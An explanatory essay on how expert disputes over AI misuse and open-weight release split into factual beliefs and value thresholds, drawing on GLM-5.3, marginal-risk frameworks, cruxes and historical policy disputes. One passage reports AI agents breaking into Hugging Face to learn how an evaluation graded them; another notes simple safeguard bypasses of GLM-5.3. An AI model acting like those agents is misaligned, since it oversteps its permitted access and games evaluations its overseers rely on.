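# Separating factual from value disagreements about AI misuse

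## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about AI misuse?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to do harm. In catastrophic misuse, the extreme case, someone uses AI to cause mass harm, for instance by starting an epidemic or disabling a whole region's power supply. Specialists disagree about how likely this is and about which restrictions on AI the danger would justify. These two disputes are easily confused, but people who agree on the size of a risk can still differ over whether to accept it, and people who back the same law sometimes do so for incompatible reasons. Evidence could in principle settle the factual part of their disagreement, but it would do little to resolve the part about what matters and how much.

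### The argument over GLM-5.3

Much of the argument in 2026 has been about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model on their own machines. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and give customers access through a website or a programming interface, where the company can screen requests and close accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to do either for people who run the model themselves.

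In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had specifically trained to find security flaws in software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of safety testing, presented the release as a benefit to defenders, and conceded that it could not control how people used the model afterwards. A month after the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's own tests of the model. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders benefit too.

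Anthropic sells closed models, so the finding suits its interests. But Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, accepts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that GLM-5.3 matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos's hacking ability caused alarm in April, and Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders. Lambert doubts that open access to such a model would be disastrous. In early autumn he argued that if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no step change. He returned to the question after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October and largely kept his view, though he admits to being nervous about it. Earlier in the year, Lambert and Xu (2026) had argued against a ban on both security and economic grounds in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be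 A Mistake*.

Two informed parties can agree on what a model can do and still hold opposite views on its release. The industry is divided in the same way. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution.

### What counts as misuse, and who counts as an expert

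Misuse requires a person who intends harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended, and loss of control is when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, discuss an example in which hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The break-in looked like a crime, but no human wanted it, so it was loss of control rather than misuse. It is evidence of what AI can do to a network, but not of how many people would like to do the same.

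The aftermath does bear on misuse policy. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model for its defence because the guardrails on American models got in the way. Safeguards that cannot tell a defender from an attacker also hinder defenders, and any estimate of what restrictions achieve has to include that harm.

Researchers define "catastrophe" by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, but they don't agree on the threshold, so two estimates of "the risk of catastrophe" may be estimates of different events. "Uplift" is more exact. It means how much access to AI raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. A very knowledgeable model can give little uplift if a search engine would have done nearly as well.

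Most of the estimates come from domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert has specialist knowledge of a subject such as virology, biosecurity or AI. Joshua Saxe, for example, is an expert in computer security. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* says he worked as a contractor for US defence and intelligence agencies, then spent four years at Meta, where he ended as technical lead for AI security. A superforecaster is a generalist who has made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Domain experts know more about how an event could happen, but when it has never happened before, neither that knowledge nor a strong forecasting record is obviously the better qualification.

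### From model to harm

A published model does not cause a catastrophe by itself. Whether one follows depends on five things:

1. Intent: how many people, groups or states want to cause mass harm.
2. Access: how many of them can get a capable model that will do as they ask.
3. Uplift: how much the model raises their chance of success.
4. Severity: how much harm follows when they succeed.
5. Defence: how much of that harm other people prevent or contain.

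A crude way to estimate the risk is to multiply these together. If two people differ by a factor of three at each of the five links, always in the same direction, their final estimates will differ by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, even though neither holds an eccentric view about any single link. Two people can also reach the same final estimate while disagreeing about the individual links.

Access is the least contested link, at least for cyberattacks, because anyone can get a fairly recent model and use it without supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and found it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. CAISI, the American testing body, found GLM-5.2's cyber ability about equal to that of a closed model from February 2026.

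Experts disagree about uplift, which is how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that a skilled and well-funded team can already penetrate any organisation it chooses, so AI adds little for such a team. That may well be right, but AI could still add a lot for attackers without the skill or the funds, whom people worried about misuse have most reason to fear.

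They also disagree about defence. Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, because defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. Lambert took a report that emergency response teams were strained in October as a sign that the system was working. Someone more worried could take the same strain as a sign that the system is close to its limit.

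In biology, the argument over uplift is about the relative importance of knowledge and hands-on work. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina accepts that AI has lowered the knowledge barrier but maintains that physical laboratory work will stay necessary for the foreseeable future. She lists as an open question how much of the overall barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time for trial and error.

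Nathan Paxton would start with intent. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), he argues that perception may drive the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons more than capability does, at least for states. Biological tools can be used for both medicine and weapons, so an observer can infer almost nothing about a user's purpose from seeing them used. A state forms its purpose long before any laboratory work, as part of its strategy towards its rivals. Paxton also draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival's ambiguous moves. If Americans describe AI as a power that might end humanity and also propose to deny China access to it, Beijing may revise its view of what Washington intends, including on bioweapons. Such mutual distrust feeds arms races.

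This argument rests on a general theory of how states behave, and testing it would require evidence about what Chinese leaders actually believe. If it holds, a restriction that cuts access could also raise intent, so nobody could estimate the links one at a time and simply multiply them.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the observation that disputants often argue about different links. It proposed that analysts ask about the marginal risk of open models rather than whether they are dangerous. Marginal risk is how much risk open models add relative to closed models, to older technology such as web search, or to some other stated reference point. The choice of reference point can decide the answer. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but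 this is less alarming given that the same information is on the public internet.

In their six-step framework, the analyst names the threat, including the attackers and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes existing defences; presents evidence of the risk that open models add; assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, with different gaps. A study of spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for one particular victim) dealt at least partly with existing risk but left out existing defences. A biosecurity study did the opposite. These gaps didn't make either study wrong, but neither could show on its own that open models had made society less safe. People who cited such studies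 against each other were often not contradicting each other.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to sexual images of real people made without their consent and found a considerable marginal risk. They judged the risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low as of February 2024, on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The disagreement over GLM-5.3 is largely about whether those assumptions still hold.

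Developers have used similar reasoning on their own releases. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), researchers retrained the open model gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with existing open and closed models. It was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. Comparing capabilities is useful, but it does not account for the monitoring a company gives up when it publishes weights.

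Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of. Two people could complete all six steps together, agree on every answer, and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of how guests on a podcast argue about AI risk, distinguishes five kinds of premises. The dispute over open models contains all five.

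A premise of current fact concerns what is true now, like AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. A forecast concerns what will be true. Lambert says that people who warn about open models have in effect made a "falsifiable prediction" that current open models will do substantial new harm by crippling cyber infrastructure. A causal premise concerns what leads to what, like Saxe's view that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

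Unclear definitions can cause disagreement. Lambert concedes that he should have defined "fine", since whether a period of expensive emergency repairs counts as fine depends on how bad a person expected things to be. Some of his critics may have been disagreeing with him only about what the word meant.

An evaluative premise concerns what is desirable. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. This argument combines a causal claim that open models prevent concentration, which could turn out false, with an evaluative premise that preventing it is worth some added danger, which no measurement of market share would refute.

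Koçak and colleagues also separate root divergences from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were resolved. If Saxe and an opponent disagree about next year's damage only because they disagree about who adopts AI faster, then the disagreement about adoption is the root, and arguing about the damage wastes their time.

### Cruxes and red flags

A crux is a belief or value that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. A factual crux is about what is true, what causes what, or what will happen. A value crux is about what matters, how much it matters, or what risk is acceptable. Most points people make in an argument are not cruxes, because they would keep their conclusion even if they gave up the point.

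The term comes from "double crux", a technique of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. CFAR first explained the technique publicly in 2016. Each person looks for a belief that their conclusion depends on. The two compare these beliefs until they find a crux they share, a statement that would change one person's mind if it proved true and the other's if it proved false. They then check it or, if they cannot, look for something observable that would count as evidence. Sabien calls the technique preliminary in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook.

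Lambert comes close to offering a crux when he distinguishes technology companies having to work extra hard from public infrastructure actually going down. It is a double crux only if the same evidence could also change Anthropic's mind, and it may not. Between April and the release of GLM-5.3, the defenders Anthropic had given Mythos to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the infrastructure stays up, Lambert can say the danger was small and Anthropic can say the head start worked, so a year without outages would not settle which of them was right about a leak in April.

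A crux also differs from a red flag, which is an event that would greatly change someone's views but that they think is unlikely. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Many sceptics would presumably revise their views if an attack happened. But a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a thousand expects to learn almost nothing by watching for one, and the two sides could wait years without getting closer to agreement. Studying a less dramatic question with an uncertain answer, such as how well novices with AI perform a laboratory task, may do more to reduce their disagreement.

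Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layered defences against AI-enabled bioweapons before the capability is undeniably advanced or, worse, demonstrated. A reader could accept everything Jetelina says about the difficulty of laboratory work and still agree with Guerra, because they think unnecessary defences are a smaller loss than an epidemic nobody prepared for. Another reader with the same beliefs about laboratory work could think the money would be better spent on diseases that are killing people now.

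## How can a dispute over policy be split into beliefs and values?

A short formula can split a policy disagreement into what each person believes about a danger and how much danger each would tolerate. It also helps show which of these differences would have to change for one person to change sides.

### A rule for restricting a release

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict the release of an AI model. Let Δp be the added risk, meaning the rise in the yearly probability of a catastrophe that the release would cause. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B the benefit that people would give up each year under the restriction. The release carries an expected loss of Δp × L a year, so the simplest rule is to restrict if

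Δp × L > B.

If we divide both sides by L, the rule becomes "restrict if Δp > t", where t = B/L. The tolerance threshold, t, is the added risk above which a person would favour the restriction, given what it costs. If L is $10 trillion and B is $5 billion a year, t is 0.05% a year, or one chance in 2,000. Anyone who accepts those two figures and thinks the added risk is higher than t should want the restriction.

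The rule assumes that the restriction removes all of the added risk. If it would remove only half, perhaps because another developer will publish a similar model anyway, the comparison should use only half of Δp. L and B must also be in the same unit, and putting deaths and lost research into one unit already involves a judgement about what matters.

A person's beliefs determine Δp, and their values largely determine the threshold t, which depends on how bad they think mass death is compared with slower science, costlier software or less freedom to use a technology. But t also depends on factual estimates, such as how many people a catastrophe would kill, how much research a restriction would delay and how many defenders would lose a tool they rely on. Separating Δp from t therefore only roughly separates facts from values, and people disagree about whether a cleaner separation is possible.

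*The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), an early analysis of arguments about publishing AI research, hypothesised that the weight people give to openness or prudence mostly comes from more specific beliefs. Some of these beliefs are about risks, including the risk that secrecy hands control of AI to a few rich companies and countries, which would count towards B. Others are about whether restricted release actually hinders malicious users, which determines how much of Δp a restriction removes. Others are about whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon, in which case careful publication habits may be worth developing now even if current systems don't need them. If the hypothesis is right, evidence could change many people's thresholds as well as their risk estimates. The paper allowed that someone who treats openness as a fundamental value may still oppose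 every restriction on principle. In the formula, that person has an infinitely high threshold, so no estimate of the risk could change their mind.

### Ana and Ben

Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether to release an AI model. Ana believes that releasing it would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and her threshold, the most added risk she would accept, is 0.05 points. Ben believes it would add 0.1 points, and his threshold is 0.5. Ana would therefore restrict the model, and Ben would release it. Their beliefs differ by a factor of 12 and their thresholds by a factor of 10.

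A swap test finds the cruxes of their disagreement. It replaces one element of one side's position with the other side's, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. The table gives Δp/t for each combination, and a value above 1 means the verdict is to restrict.

| | Ana's threshold (0.05%) | Ben's threshold (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's belief (1.2%) | 24: restrict | 2.4: restrict |
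| Ben's belief (0.1%) | 2: restrict | 0.2: release |

Ben starts in the only cell where the verdict is release. He would switch to restricting if he adopted either Ana's belief or her threshold, so each is a crux for him. Ana starts in the opposite corner. She would switch to release only if she adopted both Ben's belief and his threshold, so neither is a crux for her on its own.

Research on the risk would settle the argument only if it showed that Ana is right, because Ben would then change his verdict. Equally good evidence that Ben is right would cut Ana's estimate to a twelfth of what it was but would not change her verdict. She would not be stubborn to keep it, because an added risk of 0.1% is still twice what she is prepared to accept.

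Ana and Ben have no double crux, meaning a single question that could change either person's mind, depending on the answer. They would have one if Ana's threshold were 0.25% instead of 0.05%. She would then release the model if she adopted Ben's belief about the risk, and he would restrict it if he adopted hers, while swapping thresholds would change neither decision. Their disagreement over whether to release the model would then depend only on the size of the risk, even though their thresholds still differed by a factor of two.

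### Measuring the gap

The swap test gives only yes or no answers. To measure how much of the distance between Ana and Ben comes from each element, take the natural logarithm of Δp/t. A positive result means restrict and a negative one means release. Ana's is ln 24, or 3.18, and Ben's is ln 0.2, or −1.61, which puts them 4.79 apart. Since ln(Δp/t) equals ln Δp − ln t, that gap divides exactly into the part due to beliefs and the part due to thresholds:

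ln 12 + ln 10 = 2.485 + 2.303 ≈ 4.79.

Beliefs account for about 52% of the gap and thresholds for about 48%. If the thresholds reflect only values, the disagreement is slightly more about facts than about values.

The logarithms add up because exchanging beliefs always multiplies or divides the ratio by 12, whatever the threshold is. Verdicts don't add up because they depend only on which side of zero a person's logarithm is on. Ben is 1.61 below zero, so a shift of either 2.485 or 2.303 is enough to carry him across. Ana is 3.18 above zero, so neither shift alone is enough to carry her across. If Ben moves to Ana's position in two steps, the first step changes his verdict and the second doesn't change it again, whichever order he takes them in. The percentage of the changed verdict that is due to belief therefore has no fixed value.

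Two people can swap which of them has cruxes without the gap between them changing. Suppose Ana and Ben both learn that the restriction would cost four times what they had assumed. Her threshold rises to 0.2% and his to 2%. They still disagree about the release, and they are still 4.79 apart, with 52% of the gap due to belief and 48% to threshold. But both mixed combinations now lead to release, so Ana has two cruxes and Ben has none.

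The 48% is also an upper limit on the share of the gap due to values, at least if Ana and Ben's factual differences within the threshold all move it in the same direction as their values do. Suppose Ana's threshold comes from a loss of $10 trillion and a yearly benefit of $5 billion, and Ben's from a loss of $2 trillion and a yearly benefit of $10 billion. Suppose too that their losses differ only because Ben expects a catastrophe to kill a fifth as many people, and their benefits only because he cares twice as much about the freedom to use and study the model. The tenfold difference in thresholds is then a fivefold difference about facts multiplied by a twofold difference about values. Values contribute ln 2, or 0.69, which is about 14% of the gap. Labelling the whole threshold "values" would more than triple the estimated share of the dispute that evidence cannot resolve.

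### The Denver police bullet

Psychologists were splitting policy disputes in roughly this way in the 1970s. The best-known case comes from Kenneth Hammond of the University of Colorado, whose career Dhami and Mumpower review in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (2018). Hammond thought that many conflicts arise between people whose interests don't clash, because they draw different judgements from the same information. In 1985, he and Grassia listed what people dispute besides who gets what: the facts, the future, values, and what to do. Koçak and colleagues now look for similar kinds of premise in arguments about AI.

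In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullet because, they said, it too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was supposed to flatten on impact, stop people more reliably and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet under another name and would cause far worse injuries. The dispute led to public hearings and a draft law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (Denver Public Library, 1974). Both sides called in ballistics experts.

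Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, thought the two groups were doing each other's jobs. Politicians were arguing about how particular bullets behave, and ballistics experts were in effect deciding what the police should try to achieve. So Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which properties of a bullet mattered, and arrived at three: the chance that a person hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. They then asked the ballistics experts to rate each available bullet on those properties, but not to say which they preferred.

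Combining the answers required weights, and the policymakers could not agree on any, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the three properties equally. According to their account, quoted in Dawes (1979), *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, they found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point the chief had recommended. They report that the City Council and all other parties accepted the bullet and that the police put it into use.

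Part of the success came from the fact that a bullet can stop people better without wounding them worse, though both sides had argued in public as if it could not. In the experts' ratings, injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend on how deeply a bullet penetrates, but stopping effectiveness depended more on the width of the entry wound. A bullet could therefore improve on the standard one in all three respects, and people with different priorities could all prefer it.

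The policymakers could not settle on values, though, so Hammond and Adelman made a value judgement for them by weighting the three properties equally. But the injury and bystander ratings measured nearly the same thing, so equal weighting gave harm roughly double the weight of stopping effectiveness. Merging the two kinds of harm into one property would have given stopping effectiveness, the police's main concern, half the total weight instead of a third.

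Dawes points out that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier. Every remaining bullet was worse than some alternative on stopping effectiveness or harm and no better on the other, so the experts' ratings alone were enough to rule it out under any sensible weighting.

Dawes also uses the case to argue more generally that exact weights often matter surprisingly little. If X and Y are unrelated qualities, and one judge scores every option by X + 2Y while another uses 2X + Y, their scores will have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes adds that the qualities must not be negatively correlated, but they are among the eight bullets on the frontier. Among these, any bullet that was better at stopping people was also more harmful, so the choice depended on the weights. A simple choice between releasing a model and restricting it also depends on the weights, because release is better for users and worse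 for safety. Experts cannot rule out either option unless their ratings show that one of those effects is absent.

Denver resolved its dispute by considering more options, and Ana and Ben could do the same. On the dollar figures above, Ben expects the release to cause an average loss of $2 billion a year (0.1% of $2 trillion). He rejects the restriction because he values its cost at $10 billion. If someone found a safeguard that removed the same risk at a cost he valued at $1 billion, he would accept it, and Ana probably would too, without either of them changing a belief or a value.

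In 1988 Adelman drew on cases like this one to propose that policymakers should answer for judgements about what ought to be, that technical experts should answer for judgements about what is or will be, and that an explicit calculation should combine the two so that everyone can see what each judgement implies. The calculation also guards against inconsistent judgement, a source of conflict studied in Hammond's laboratory tradition. In experiments that Dhami and Mumpower describe, pairs of people with opposed ways of reading a set of imperfect clues had to agree on a series of estimates. Their approaches became more alike as they worked together, but they kept disagreeing because each applied the new approach less consistently than the old one. In Berndt Brehmer's work in the 1970s, this inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the remaining differences in approach did. Two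 real people may likewise disagree about a release partly because one of them has failed to work out what their own numbers imply, and not only because their beliefs or values differ.

### A dispute over power lines

The Denver experts were willing to rate the bullets. Allan Mazur wanted to know whether the factual half of a dispute could still be handled separately when the experts were hostile to each other. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter adapted from their 1979 article, Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) first answer critics who had objected that no statement of fact is wholly free of values. They reply that it need not be, so long as people remove the blatant value claims. Values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a decision, can stay. With a nuclear power plant, for example, people can ask how many cancers a year it will cause,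 and separately how many they should accept in exchange for its electricity. These questions correspond closely to Δp and t.

Mazur and his co-authors think the greater obstacle is that people in a dispute tend to phrase factual claims so that nobody can refute them. A claim that something *can* cause harm is almost impossible to refute, because an opponent would have to rule out every possible harm. The word "probably" has no agreed cut-off. One critic of supersonic aircraft proposed to show that their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to" 20%, which even a tiny reduction would confirm. They think outright trickery is only occasionally to blame. An expert under attack, particularly one with few resources who is opposing an established position, will naturally prefer claims that are hard to refute.

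Mazur tested the idea on a controversy over high-voltage transmission lines, which citizens' groups in upstate New York and Minnesota opposed. He was interested in a proposed "science court", in which experts would argue disputed facts before scientifically trained judges. Before any hearing, a referee would have to get the two sides to state exactly what they disagreed about. Mazur acted as the referee by post. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, of the Veterans Administration hospital in Syracuse, thought the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous. Four experts on the other side had argued that the fields were not dangerous. The two sides had been in this dispute since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

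Marino and Becker's first list had three claims: that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that fields from the lines were likely to do so, and that nobody could show that any such effect was harmless. Most of the opposing experts called the list vague and untestable, with good reason. But the exchange immediately cleared up one misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one of the experts thought biological effects were impossible, and he told Mazur that he did not think so.

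The revised list was much better. It alleged that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from an unexposed group in growth, biological stress, behaviour, and the working of the heart and nervous system. For each it named things to measure, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. A study could now count against the claim if it compared the two groups and found no more difference than chance would produce. Two of the four opposing experts found the list specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge. He or she wanted exact field strengths and a fixed list of measurements, so that Marino and Becker could not keep adding new ones if the first set showed nothing. The fourth did not comment.

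The process stopped when the experts who thought the lines safe refused to debate the list in anything resembling a science court. Some feared that a hearing would give Marino undeserved credibility, and one worried that an untried court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur and his co-authors concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, and that a side with little to gain from a factual inquiry will refuse to take part. They still thought such an inquiry worth holding for the benefit of people who had not yet taken a side.

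This was a single trial, and two of the three people who wrote it up were parties to the dispute, although Mazur says he worked independently of them until it was over. It is fair evidence that a referee can get hostile experts to separate a factual claim from a policy demand, but not that this brings agreement, since nobody went on to do the study. The lesson about wording also applies to AI. "AI could help someone start an epidemic" has the same defects as Marino and Becker's first list. An experiment could contradict a more specific claim, such as that novices with a particular model will complete a particular laboratory task more often than novices with only a search engine.

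### From consumer products to nuclear power

Other disputes may divide less neatly than those over bullets and power lines. In *Patterns of Conflict About Risky Technologies*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1984) collected and classified 162 technological disputes, and described six levels of conflict, from purely factual to purely value-laden. Disputes over consumer products and drugs were mainly about facts, while those over nuclear power and genetic engineering were extremely value-laden. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards suggested managing a conflict differently depending on its type and level, which implies that more research is a sensible response to some disputes but not others.

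They also found that features of a technology other than its risks often shape the debate. In the power-line dispute, for example, farmers objected to utilities forcing them to sell land, and some opponents disliked the lines because they would encourage the building of nuclear plants. In the formula, such objections belong to B, as costs or benefits unrelated to Δp, so arguing only about the size of the risk won't address them.

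Classifying a whole controversy does not show why any two people in it disagree. Even when a dispute is mostly about values, two people in it may share the same values and differ only over a probability. If Ana raised her threshold to match Ben's, she would still want to restrict the model and he would still want to release it, but only because they disagreed about whether the added risk is 1.2% or 0.1%.

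## Can beliefs and values be separated cleanly?

Ana and Ben's disagreement separates cleanly into beliefs and values because each starts with one number for the added risk, Δp, and another for the tolerance threshold, t. Real experts have to work their numbers out, and their values can affect how they do it. It can also be hard for others to tell which of the two numbers explains an expert's position.

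### How much evidence is enough?

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that values are part of scientific reasoning itself. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He did not base his argument on scientists' choice of problems or their personal biases, since critics could reply that the choice comes before the science and the biases are just mistakes. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting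 a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a doctor wants to vaccinate children against polio and a vet wants to vaccinate a monkey from the same batch. Both need to know whether the batch is free of live virus, but the doctor needs to be surer. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both must use one standard, and the doctor's stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. The scientist can instead tell both how probable it is that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide. On this view, experts on AI misuse should estimate Δp and leave t to whoever makes the decision.

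Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His own view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and he admitted that its difficulties "may be fatal" to it. But he thought those difficulties would not make Rudner's view tenable.

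Jeffrey seems to have the stronger argument. A forecaster can put a risk at 3% without accepting that 3% is exactly right. But the forecaster still has to decide when to stop looking for evidence and publish the number, and higher stakes are a good reason to keep looking. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. For example, an adviser who has to call a risk either "low" or "moderate" must decide where "low" ends.

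### The same slides, counted three times

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. One of her cases is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of the females' livers for tumours. Pathologists reclassified the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not readily agree, so they voted.

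Counting every borderline case as a tumour may make dioxin look too dangerous and lead to needlessly costly regulation, while counting none may make it look too safe and lead to more cancer. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly across the groups. But at the two higher doses, where most of the borderline cases were, dioxin had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received those doses.

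A government that sees only the final estimate of cancer risk cannot correct for choices like these. Researchers can still apply Jeffrey's advice to the individual choices. A pathologist could record a slide as 60% likely to show a tumour, or an analyst could publish the result under both the strict and the lenient count. That works well when only a few choices matter. A study with ten such yes-or-no choices has 1,024 combinations, and the researchers will have to judge which are worth reporting.

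### When does a null result count as reassurance?

Developers of AI models face inductive risk when they test whether a model helps novices plan an attack. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well Beam and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection says that the study is "not statistically significant" and included no laboratory work, but it used the results as one input in judging Beam's marginal risk.

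A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. The University of Oxford, describing a paper in the journal *PNAS*, says that about half of research papers and conference presentations make this mistake. Such a result is more reassuring when the study has high power, meaning a high chance of detecting an effect of a given size. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found no significant benefit from AI in a laboratory trial, but calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

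Suppose a reader thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. A non-significant result had a 64% chance if AI doubled the odds and about a 95% chance if it made no difference, assuming a 5% rate of false alarms. Learning only that the result was not significant should lower the reader's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. With 90% power, the probability would have fallen to about 10%. People with different values can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about whether 40% is low enough to release a model.

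In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) build their answer into a rule for when a model gives "material uplift" for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The model must improve at least one measure of an attack plan's quality by at least 10% of that measure's range, and this must be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The improvement must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan.

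These conditions reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a real effect. If a real effect had an 80% chance of passing each of the two comparisons, independently, it would pass both only 64% of the time but at least one 96% of the time. Someone who mainly fears delaying a useful product therefore has reason to require both, while one is enough for someone more worried about an epidemic. Gupta and colleagues insist that researchers fix such criteria in advance, which at least lets readers see the judgement and dispute it.

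Times Higher Education's *'Flawed' use of non-significant data 'killing further research'* reports a proposed remedy, equivalence testing, which can show that an effect is too small to matter. Researchers must first specify the smallest effect that would matter, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices counts as meaningful. A rise of two percentage points might be alarming for a step towards a weapon but trivial for a harmless task.

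People can also disagree about who has to prove what when a result is inconclusive. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the debate, Righetti assumes that policymakers must prove models dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, a common practice in high-risk sectors. After an inconclusive trial, a developer could release the model under the first rule but not under the second. Evidence about how often each rule leads to mistakes would help people choose between them, but they would still have to decide which mistakes are worse.

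### What choices reveal

Even when a person's values don't influence their beliefs, an observer may find it hard to tell the two apart. Suppose one person thinks that releasing a model would add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm. Another thinks it would add 0.1 points to the risk of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units. Both expect the release to add an average of 1 unit of harm a year. Both will therefore support a restriction that does 0.8 units of harm a year and oppose one that does 1.2. Choices of this kind don't show which person thinks the catastrophe is more likely and which thinks it would be worse.

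This difference affects how the two people respond to new evidence. If research showed that the added risk was only 0.05 points, the first person's expected loss would fall to 0.05 units and the second's to 0.5, so both would drop a restriction that costs 0.8. If the added risk turned out to be 0.2 points, the first person would drop the restriction but the second would support it more strongly than before. An observer who had assumed that they held the same belief because they took the same position would not have expected this.

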